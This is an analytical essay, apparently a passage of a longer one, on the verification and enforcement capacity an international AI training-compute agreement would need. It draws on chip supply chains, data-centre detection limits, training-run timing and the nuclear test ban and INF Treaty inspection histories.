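# How much inspection and enforcement capacity an international agreement on AI training compute needs

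## What a compute agreement has to watch and be able to stop

An international agreement on AI training compute would be a form of arms control in which member states limit how much computing power anyone on their territory may use to train a single AI system. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it along the way. Compute is the processing that chips do during training, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The core of such an agreement is a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which the parties either forbid a run or require the developer to declare it and let others monitor it.

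No international agreement on AI training compute exists. Those who propose one think advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and doubt that rival states would hold back on trust alone, so someone would have to check that they comply. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement, and it takes inspectors, cameras and satellites. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do to stop, reverse or punish a violation once they find one, and it may take much more. How much capacity each needs depends on what there is to watch and, perhaps even more, on how quickly a violation would be completed.

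### Why the limit falls on chips

AI developers need algorithms, data and compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider compute the easiest of these to control because it is hardware, whereas algorithms and data are information that anyone can copy and carry across a border. They also expect compute to stay central however AI methods change, because specialised AI chips outperform other hardware by so much.

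The best-known of these chips is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Analysts often measure quantities of chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total processing speed. Large numbers of chips are hard to overlook. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock, roughly the average use of 8,000 American homes, and all of that power becomes heat that the building has to remove.

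Very few firms can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, describes the bottlenecks. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that high-bandwidth memory. ASML of the Netherlands is the sole maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Anyone who wants to count new AI chips therefore has few companies to monitor.

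Compute is only a proxy for risk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of a pre-training run (the first and usually largest stage of training) as that proxy, but they warn that a future agreement might also have to cover later stages of training and the everyday running of finished models.

The proposals also disagree on how large a training run to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them, four of which set a threshold. A draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, puts the ban at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both put it at 10²⁷. The MIRI draft would also monitor runs above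 10²² FLOP, while Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence from 10²⁵. The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, and most of what follows about inspectors and soldiers depends on that difference.

### Five steps of presence

An agreement's monitoring presence is the people and equipment it places at or near the sites it covers. This presence can range from nothing to troops.

1. Remote observation. A state watches from outside with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms controllers call national technical means. It needs nobody's permission. Harack and colleagues think this works for the broad shape of what another state is doing, such as its investment in chips and power plants, and poorly for what the chips are computing.
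2. Visits. Inspectors arrive, count the chips, install cameras, check that declared chips have not left the building, and go home. Scher and Thiergart believe that inspections of this kind could begin immediately if governments granted access. A visit may be routine, or it may be a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice at a site that one party suspects.
3. Resident inspectors. They live at or beside the site, so they can notice a change on the day it happens. They can report it, but they have no means of preventing it.
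4. A tripwire force. This is a body of troops too small to win a fight, stationed where an attack on it would be expected to bring in a larger force. At a data center its purpose would be to make it dangerous for the host government to throw the inspectors out or take the site back.
5. Halting capacity. Somebody other than the violator can physically stop the computing, whether by a switch, a power cut, seizure of the chips or destruction of the building.

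Each step intrudes more on the host country than the one before, but does not always require more staff. Keeping resident inspectors at several hundred sites would take far more people than running a control room with a shutoff switch. The capacity to halt a data center can also be outside the country, since aircraft can destroy a building from a distant base. Adding inspectors makes it more likely that a violation is found, but inspectors cannot shut down a data center whose owner refuses.

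### Watching declared sites, tracking new chips, finding undeclared ones

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that someone must control the compute wherever there is enough of it to break the agreement. They split this into three jobs, and the staff and equipment each job needs depend on different factors.

The work of watching declared sites grows with the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime they think would be technically sufficient. Inspectors have continuing access to the chips. Tamper-proof cameras, meters on the power and network lines, and security features on the chips record activity, and a verifier re-runs declared work to check that the results match. If doubt remains, the chips are switched off and inspectors confirm that they stay off. The last resort is to shut down the whole facility, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable because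 the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point.

That is technically true, but the operator controls the power, and an operator acting for a government that has decided to break the agreement will not cut it. Shutdown is therefore reliable only if someone else can cut the power.

Much of the monitoring equipment is also unfinished. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing would be unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they review need years of research first, but they add that access can often substitute for technology, since an inspector on site can do part of what a secure chip might do later. If so, people would do most of the monitoring at first, and an agreement that states concluded in a hurry would probably need more inspectors on its first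 day than some years later.

Tracking new chips involves far fewer places. Monitors follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared data center, and if they lose confidence in a factory, its production stops. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect a secret factory for frontier AI chips to be feasible in the coming years, because such plants are too large and complex. Theft or diversion in transit is a more ordinary worry, and it grows as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

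The hard task is finding undeclared sites, which are facilities that a party should have reported but did not. The chips for such a site may already exist. The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large facilities, so a serious search would find more. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

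Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if chip tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only when a state joined, because no new chips could reach such a site afterwards. The heaviest searching comes at the start, when the inspectorate has the least experience, and this affects how much capacity should be in place on the first day. In practice, inspectors would have to search again, for smaller buildings, whenever the parties lowered the threshold, because clusters that had been too small to matter would now count.

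Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Their reasons include that the chip supply chain is narrow and that covert data centers are hard to detect.

### How small a site satellites can find

The evidence on that difficulty is thin but fairly consistent. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that uses satellite images to distinguish data centers from other buildings. It found every data center in its sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Those four cases don't establish 10 MW as a sharp boundary. The perfect hit rate above 10 MW also doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier wrongly flags, and inspectors would have to visit each of those.

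Cooling gives a physical reason to believe the pattern anyway. A 10 MW facility fits into about 2,000 square metres and needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. This is unusual for such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings at or below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, the same kind that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have. A facility with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, with the sort of air conditioning found on nearly half of American commercial buildings.

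Electricity records have the same problem. A utility company can see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the utility has to be willing to share its records. A 1 MW load looks like that of a large hospital.

The lower the size threshold, the more buildings there are to check. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The number above 1 MW must lie between those two ranges. Pilz and Heim counted all data centers, not only those used for AI, and thought they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese ones. The counts also predate much of the recent construction boom, but they are good enough to give a sense of scale. An inspectorate could plausibly visit every large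 data center in the world, but not tens of thousands of small ones, let alone the ordinary buildings that resemble them.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A state that is trying to hide can weaken most of these signals. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that this is uncertain, since the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research and intelligence agencies may be able to see more than the public can.

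Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at detection. It doesn't cover what the other parties would do next, what they would need in order to do it, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. That omission matters because finding a hidden site is useful only if there is still time to act.

### How long a forbidden run takes

The time available follows from a short formula:

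run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, ten thousand of them do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The same calculation for other sizes gives the following.

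| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These are round numbers. Lower-precision arithmetic could make a run about twice as fast, and bad organisation might make it take twice as long. Neither difference would matter much, because the thresholds are a thousand times apart.

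Warning time is the time between when a violation is detected and when it achieves its purpose. For a training run, it is the time left in the run when someone notices. Suppose inspectors visit a site once every 30 days, and a forbidden run on 10,000 chips starts on a random day. With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would visit nearly a hundred times before the run reached it. At 10²⁵, they would almost certainly visit once, with about two weeks of the run left on average. At 10²⁴, there is only about a one in ten chance of a visit during the run. Inspectors might find traces afterwards, but by then the trained model is a file that its owner can copy and move elsewhere, so shutting down the data center would punish the violation without undoing it.

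A lower threshold therefore adds sites to the list and also changes which kind of presence is useful. If 10,000 chips need eight years, satellites and occasional visits may well be enough, and governments have time to argue, impose sanctions and send more inspectors. If the run takes a month, resident inspectors become much more valuable than visiting ones, and whoever is going to stop the run must already have authority to act. Three days leaves almost no time for decisions, so either the capacity to halt the run has to be ready beforehand, at the site or within easy reach of it, or the chips have to be off by default so that switching them on is itself the alarm. A tripwire force also suits this situation, because if outside help would come too late to save the site, the remaining option is to make the host government reluctant to seize it.

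Strict thresholds may still be enforceable, because the warning time depends on the ratio between the threshold and the largest unmonitored cluster, and drafters can influence both. The MIRI draft, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, would require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. A single cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Miotti and colleagues would cap each facility at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s at full speed, so a compliant facility would need about eight years to reach their ban at 10²⁷. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, which cuts that time to nine or ten months. These limits lengthen the warning time at sites that obey them. At a hidden site, the warning time depends on how many chips searchers can miss. If they can miss 100,000, the site could reach a threshold of 10²⁴ in seven hours.

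Pooling makes this worse, because developers can train one model across many data centers at once. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Such a site draws roughly 5 MW, which is between the size of the largest facility that Clymer's classifier missed and the smallest size at which it found every facility. Splitting up the work is somewhat less efficient, but even if utilisation fell by half, twenty of these sites would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in six days, compared with three days for a single site of 100,000 chips. Harack and colleagues plan for the pessimistic case, in which the efficiency loss is minimal and inspectors have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

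Pooling does create more places for the violator to get caught. If searchers had a one-in-five chance of finding each of twenty sites, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one about 99% of the time. How much that helps the searchers depends on whether finding one site leads them to the rest before the training run is finished. Smaller sites are also harder to find, because they employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

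The compute needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling as algorithms improve, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same dangers. How fast the need will fall is uncertain. If it halved every year, for example, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to become 10²⁴ in a little over three years, and 10,000 hidden chips would reach the threshold in three days instead of a month. Better chips and training methods that need less communication also make inspection harder, because they let a given amount of compute fit into smaller buildings. An inspectorate that was the right size when the agreement began could be too small and too slow within a few years.

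### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are discussing AI risk, but none of the terms announced so far limits training compute or gives a foreign inspector the right to enter a data center. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). That month the two governments also agreed to hold further talks to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into how to define it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The most concrete item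 was reported by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to the summary of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Leicht and Singer had noted that Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down, though Singer thought this might change, and that the science of verification was still "nascent" (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). Britain's proposals go somewhat further. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's 2027 G20 presidency, which would cover human control, openness about risks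 and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, meet in Miami in mid-December.

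## Three inspections or seven: the nuclear test ban talks, 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1963. By early 1963 they disagreed most visibly over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits, and the United States asked for seven. The State Department has since published many of the internal American papers in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, so readers can check the basis for these numbers.

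### Why anyone needed to visit

Governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the air or the sea from outside the country that set it off. But an explosion deep underground gives off little except a tremor, and parts of the Soviet Union have frequent earthquakes. Seismologists could often tell a test from an earthquake by the shape of the waves, but every year some tremors would remain that they could not classify. To identify one of these, a team would have to visit the site and look for signs such as sunken ground or radioactive debris.

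The type of rock determined how large a test could escape notice. In February 1963 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, put the limit at one kiloton in granite, two in limestone and 10 to 20 in tuff, a soft volcanic rock that muffles the shock. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), the CIA director, John McCone, recorded Foster's figures from a talk between them.

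Estimates of how hard it would be to detect underground tests kept changing. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to agree on detection methods, a conference that Scoville describes from the American side in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. American underground tests that autumn gave weaker signals than the experts had expected, which made detection look harder. A research program called Vela later made it look easier. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*, Kennedy concluded from the new data in July 1962 that a worldwide network could have 50 stations instead of 180, with 5 inside the Soviet Union instead of 19. Some of that reduction came from accepting a less sensitive system. One official put the smaller network's capability at 20 kilotons in tuff, compared with an estimated one kiloton for the original Geneva design, though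 the two figures may not refer to the same rock.

Even estimates of the number of unexplained tremors varied. Foster told McCone to expect 40 or 50 a year in the Soviet Union. Twelve days later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number at about 60, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

### From twenty inspections to seven

The United States at first insisted that the number of inspections should follow from the science. It rejected any quota that rested on "a purely political decision" in *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, a background paper apparently from 1960. That August the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, while the United States suggested twenty, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

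The talks then went badly for two years. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, ending an informal moratorium that had held for nearly three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that doubts about verification and domestic pressure to test had been among the strains on the negotiations. In November Moscow withdrew its offer of three inspections and said the West wanted them only to send in "NATO spies".

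The West reduced the number of inspections it wanted anyway. The State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27* records that by July 1962 American officials were considering twelve, though Secretary of State Dean Rusk pointed out that no number was negotiable while Moscow refused all inspections. That autumn the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. Foster later maintained, in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*, that Dean had said eight to ten inspections, while the Soviets insisted he had said two to four. Khrushchev wrote in December to accept what he took to be an American offer. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that eight to ten was already a large cut from an earlier demand of twelve to twenty. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspection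 unnecessary and was conceding two or three only for the sake of an agreement.

The American position was softer in private than in public. Official policy in early February 1963 was ten inspections, but Foster told McCone that six would do. McNamara thought six, or eight to ten, would make the chance of discovery high enough to rule out a significant test. Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, advised that the Soviets would never go above five. Washington settled on seven that month.

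In April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the remaining gap "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also raised neutral countries' idea of a quota of inspections that would cover several years and be used as needed. A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the quota at 30 inspections, or slightly more than four a year, but the State Department denied that the envoys had discussed a specific number with Khrushchev.

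Kennedy and Macmillan described another deadlock in the same letter. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections and leave the procedures for later, while they wanted most of the procedures settled first. Their position was reasonable, because seven inspections are worth little if the team may search only a small area or arrives in the wrong place.

### What the inspections could catch

Suppose there are N suspicious events in a year, that D of them are secret tests, and that inspectors pick n of them at random. The chance that they pick at least one test is

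P = 1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^D

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n events out of N, so the fraction is the share of all possible selections that contain no test. With 50 events, five of them tests, and three inspections, there are 19,600 ways to choose three events, and 14,190 of these (72%) miss all five tests. The inspectors therefore catch at least one test 28% of the time. The approximation treats each test as if it were selected independently and gives a slightly lower figure, 27%. For seven inspections, the exact answer is 55% and the approximation gives 53%.

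The table shows the exact results for 50 events, close to Foster's estimate, and for 25.

| Inspections a year | 50 events, 1 test | 50 events, 5 tests | 25 events, 1 test | 25 events, 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% | 12% | 50% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% | 28% | 84% |
| 10 | 20% | 69% | 40% | 94% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% | 80% | over 99% |

Three or seven random inspections would probably have missed a single test among 50 events, and even twenty would have missed it more often than not. The choice between three and seven mattered only if the Soviets needed a series of tests, and American officials disagreed about whether a series could be hidden. Foster's staff thought Moscow could probably conduct one test or a few undetected, but that inspectors would discover a meaningful series. McCone thought the Soviets could run a useful series without detection if they planned carefully and used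 several locations. McNamara's six to ten inspections look adequate if Foster's staff was right and inadequate if McCone was.

The comparison with AI is least encouraging here. One training run above the threshold may be the entire violation, so the columns for a single test are the ones that apply to a compute agreement. But inspectors have more time to detect a training run, which can last for days or months, than a nuclear test, which is over in an instant. They can also visit the data center a month later, whereas the tremor from a test happens only once.

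The sampling formula also overstates the inspectors' chance of catching a test. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, written for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lists four probabilities that McNamara had separated: that instruments detect the event, that inspectors select it from among the others, that the area they search includes the test site, and that they recognise the test if it does. The formula covers only the selection. If each of the other three probabilities were 80%, an invented figure, their product would be 51%. Seven inspections would then have about a 7% chance of catching a single test, instead of 14%, and about a 31% chance of catching at least one of five.

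### Leads, and a violator who plans ahead

Real inspectors would use intelligence to choose which events to visit, rather than choosing at random. Foster thought American intelligence could explain perhaps half of the 50 suspicious events without a visit, leaving 25. Three inspections among 25 events are as likely to catch a single test as six among 50. In theory, good intelligence would therefore improve the chance of detection as much as doubling the quota, and the United States could use it without Khrushchev's consent.

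It had two weaknesses. The first was that analysts can dismiss a tremor caused by a real test. If they wrongly cleared one real test in five, seven inspections would have a 22% chance of catching a single test instead of 28%, which is still better than choosing at random. The second was more serious. Foster was relying largely on intercepted communications, and McCone pointed out that the Soviets could cut off this source by building land lines. An inspectorate kept small because it has good leads can suddenly become too small if it loses them.

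A violator can also plan around the inspector. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, by the RAND Corporation mathematician Dresher (1962), models an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to use over a period. One of its examples is seismic events under a test ban. The model was an early inspection game, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines as a model in which any violation is a strategic choice by someone who takes the inspector's plans into account.

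In a very small game of this kind, a state has two occasions on which it could hide a test, and the inspector has one inspection. The state gains one point for a test that escapes detection, loses one for a test that the inspector catches, and gets nothing if it does not test. It can see whether the inspector has used the inspection. An inspector who always chooses the same occasion invites a test on the other. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first occasion with a probability of one third, and the state's best plan is to test on the first occasion with the same probability. A test then escapes four times in nine, and the inspector catches one once in nine. In the other four cases the state never tests, because the inspector can still inspect on the second occasion.

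So an inspection held in reserve prevents four times as many tests as one that is used catches. A violator can wait to test until an annual quota runs out, which is a good argument for the multi-year quota that the neutral countries suggested.

Deterrence also depends on the penalty. If the chance of detection is P, a violator can expect to lose by cheating once the penalty exceeds (1 − P)/P times the gain. For one test among 50 events, that threshold is about 16 times the gain with three inspections and about 6 times with seven. For a series of five tests, it is 2.6 times with three inspections and 0.8 times with seven. The Joint Chiefs noted in a February 1963 memorandum (State Department 1963) that deterrence depended on more than the number of inspections. In the test ban, the main penalty was that the other side would resume testing. A regime with a weak penalty needs many more inspections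 to deter the same violation, and if the penalty is weak enough, no realistic number is sufficient.

### Whether deeper limits need more inspection

In *Comprehensive Arms-Limitation Systems*, published in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, argued that deeper arms limits require more inspection. This relationship became known as Wiesner's curve. Twenty hidden missiles add little to a state's force if it and its rival keep a thousand each, but double it if they keep twenty each. Inspectors therefore have to find smaller violations as the legal forces shrink. Likewise, they have to find smaller hidden clusters of chips as a training threshold falls.

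The Soviet government rejected the sequence. Its negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin maintained that general and complete disarmament had to come before inspection and control of armaments, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Wiesner's approach required only modest inspection at the start, but for the Soviet Union even that meant opening the country to inspectors while its opponents were still armed.

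There is also a technical objection, that the kind of limit can matter more than its depth. A ban on a whole class of weapon may be easier to check than a ceiling, because a single sighting proves a violation and inspectors don't have to count weapons. The test ban partly fits Wiesner's idea because the broader ban needed more inspection, but the need rose in a jump. Banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water required no visits, while adding underground tests would have required several a year. The inspection burden for compute would probably also jump, at the size below which satellites can't pick out data centers.

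### Access that reassures also exposes

Wiesner's curve describes how much inspection a limit needs, but not how much a government can bear. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) centres its explanation on the second question. Monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to show that it is complying, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. If the watching side needs more access than the other side can safely give, no deal is possible, even when both states would be better off with less arming.

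The test ban talks closely match this account. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson reported on his way home from Moscow in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and keeping their locations secret helped protect them. Thompson expected Khrushchev to accept at most one or two inspections a year, and probably none.

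Kennedy had offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, but on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that the Soviet Union would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Khrushchev compared the American assurances to those of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

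The same day, the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the three environments that needed no inspection. The three governments signed that treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it 80 to 19. Underground testing stayed legal, and by the end of August American agencies were preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests.

The gap of four inspections a year does not fully explain the failure to reach a complete ban. By July the Soviets were offering no inspections, so a compromise between three and seven was no longer possible, and the procedures were still unsettled. In February McCone had objected that a ban would stop American weapons development without guaranteeing that the Soviets stopped too, and a treaty with five inspections might well have failed in the Senate. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also does not easily explain the timing, because Khrushchev had accepted two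 or three inspections for about half a year and the danger to his missiles did not obviously grow in that time. The amount of inspection a government will tolerate seems to change with politics. Vaynman argues similarly in a 2026 book that uncertainty after changes such as a new leadership can make agreements possible, some with light monitoring and some with intensive verification.

### The same argument about data centers

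In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Daley argues that the 1963 figures of three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

The American papers mostly support this. Within a few weeks officials treated ten, eight, seven and six inspections as acceptable, while their estimates of unexplained tremors ranged from 40 to 60. Khrushchev said outright that his number had no technical purpose. But technical evidence also limited the choice. Vela's results allowed Washington to come down from twenty, and Dean told Kuznetsov that the number of inspections was related to the number of unidentified events. Daley accepts this, saying that technical evidence limits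 the plausible range while political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

Opponents of a complete test ban emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion by testing in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but they relied on the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban. Allan Krass wrote in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that such claims had come to be suspected as a cover for opposition, although most arms control proposals still raised genuine worries about verification. Seymour Melman, who edited the 1958 study *Inspection for Disarmament*, had already written that flawless inspection was both unattainable and unnecessary. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise advises those verifying limits on AI to avoid worst-case planning.

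Daley thinks AI makes the old trade-off worse. Someone who monitors a training cluster could learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. The analysis that reveals a forbidden run can also extract secrets from innocent records, including ones collected years earlier. A government that fears this will restrict access. That leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter verification, and this in turn requires more access. Better monitoring technology can therefore make a deal harder to reach. The argument is untested because nobody has tried such a regime, but the first half of the loop did occur with Khrushchev, who feared spying and limited inspections.

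Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Harriman's proposal to keep someone in the room was a crude version of this. Daley admits it is conjecture whether filterability can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. He also wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, as a scientific group did for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

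Daley acknowledges a limit to the analogy. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. If the winner of an AI race could expect a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept any monitoring, regardless of the number of inspections.

Detection comes too late once the owner has copied the model, so Daley wants continuous evidence during training and a rapid procedure for challenges. Daley suggests closer inspection and a suspension of market access as consequences, which might deter a government that is considering cheating but would not stop a training run three days from finishing.

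## Inspectors living at the factory gate: the INF Treaty

In July 1963 Khrushchev refused to accept even one inspection a year. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Under the treaty, American inspectors moved to a closed Soviet city near the Urals the following July to watch a missile factory around the clock, and Soviet inspectors began doing the same in Utah.

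The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The *INF Treaty Text* (1987) lists the existing types in two groups. The longer-range group, above 1,000 kilometres, consisted of the American Pershing II and BGM-109G cruise missile and the Soviet SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. The shorter-range group consisted of the American Pershing IA and the Soviet SS-12 and SS-23. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

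### Why one factory needed a permanent watch

After the ban, the Soviet Union kept building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) told the Senate that the first stage of the SS-25 looked from the outside like the first stage of the banned SS-20. The same factory, at Votkinsk, had assembled both missiles.

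The two missiles also travelled in similar canisters and railcars. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, reports that the second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres. The Americans at Votkinsk were there largely to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

The United States had no comparable factory, so for reciprocity the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987.

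### What the inspectors did, and what they could not open

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's site. The inspection protocol, reproduced in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, set out how they should check what left the site.

1. The host kept an agreed perimeter around the site, and inspectors could patrol it. Anything that could hold a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave through one gate, with at most one road and one rail line. The site could have two other exits, which sensors monitored.
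2. Before a large shipment reached the gate, the host declared whether it contained a missile or stage at least as big as a banned one.
3. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile or stage, it drove on.
4. If the vehicle was big enough but the host had declared no missile, inspectors could look inside. The host then had to show that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile.
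5. If the host had declared a missile, inspectors could measure its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could also have the front of a canister opened and look in.

The inspectors could not enter the factory or take a missile out of its canister. At Votkinsk the Americans also agreed not to inspect any shipment smaller than an SS-20 canister.

The daily work was simple but needed a lot of people. Harahan writes that in the first weeks at Votkinsk, a shift was a duty officer and three inspectors, and the whole team was about 25 people. The full team of 30 later included up to 23 contractor employees, among them engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week, and the Soviet inspectors checked large cargo with a tape measure and a measuring rod.

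The Americans regarded their X-ray scanner, CargoScan, as essential, but it did not start operating until 21 March 1990, more than 20 months after the first inspectors arrived. Until then, the inspectors relied on outside measurements and the eight openings a year. This supports Scher and Thiergart's view that access can substitute for technology, at least for a while.

CargoScan also caused the worst dispute. On 1 March 1990 the American commander at Votkinsk, Roy Peterson, asked to scan a railcar with a missile inside. Soviet officials had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready, and the railcar sat in a building in the American compound for eight days. Then the factory announced that it was taking the railcar out. Peterson protested, had photographs taken, and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James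 Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both capitals spent five days at the factory, and scanning began before the end of the month. The inspectors documented the problem within hours, but they could not have stopped the railcars from leaving.

### Short-notice inspections and the agency behind them

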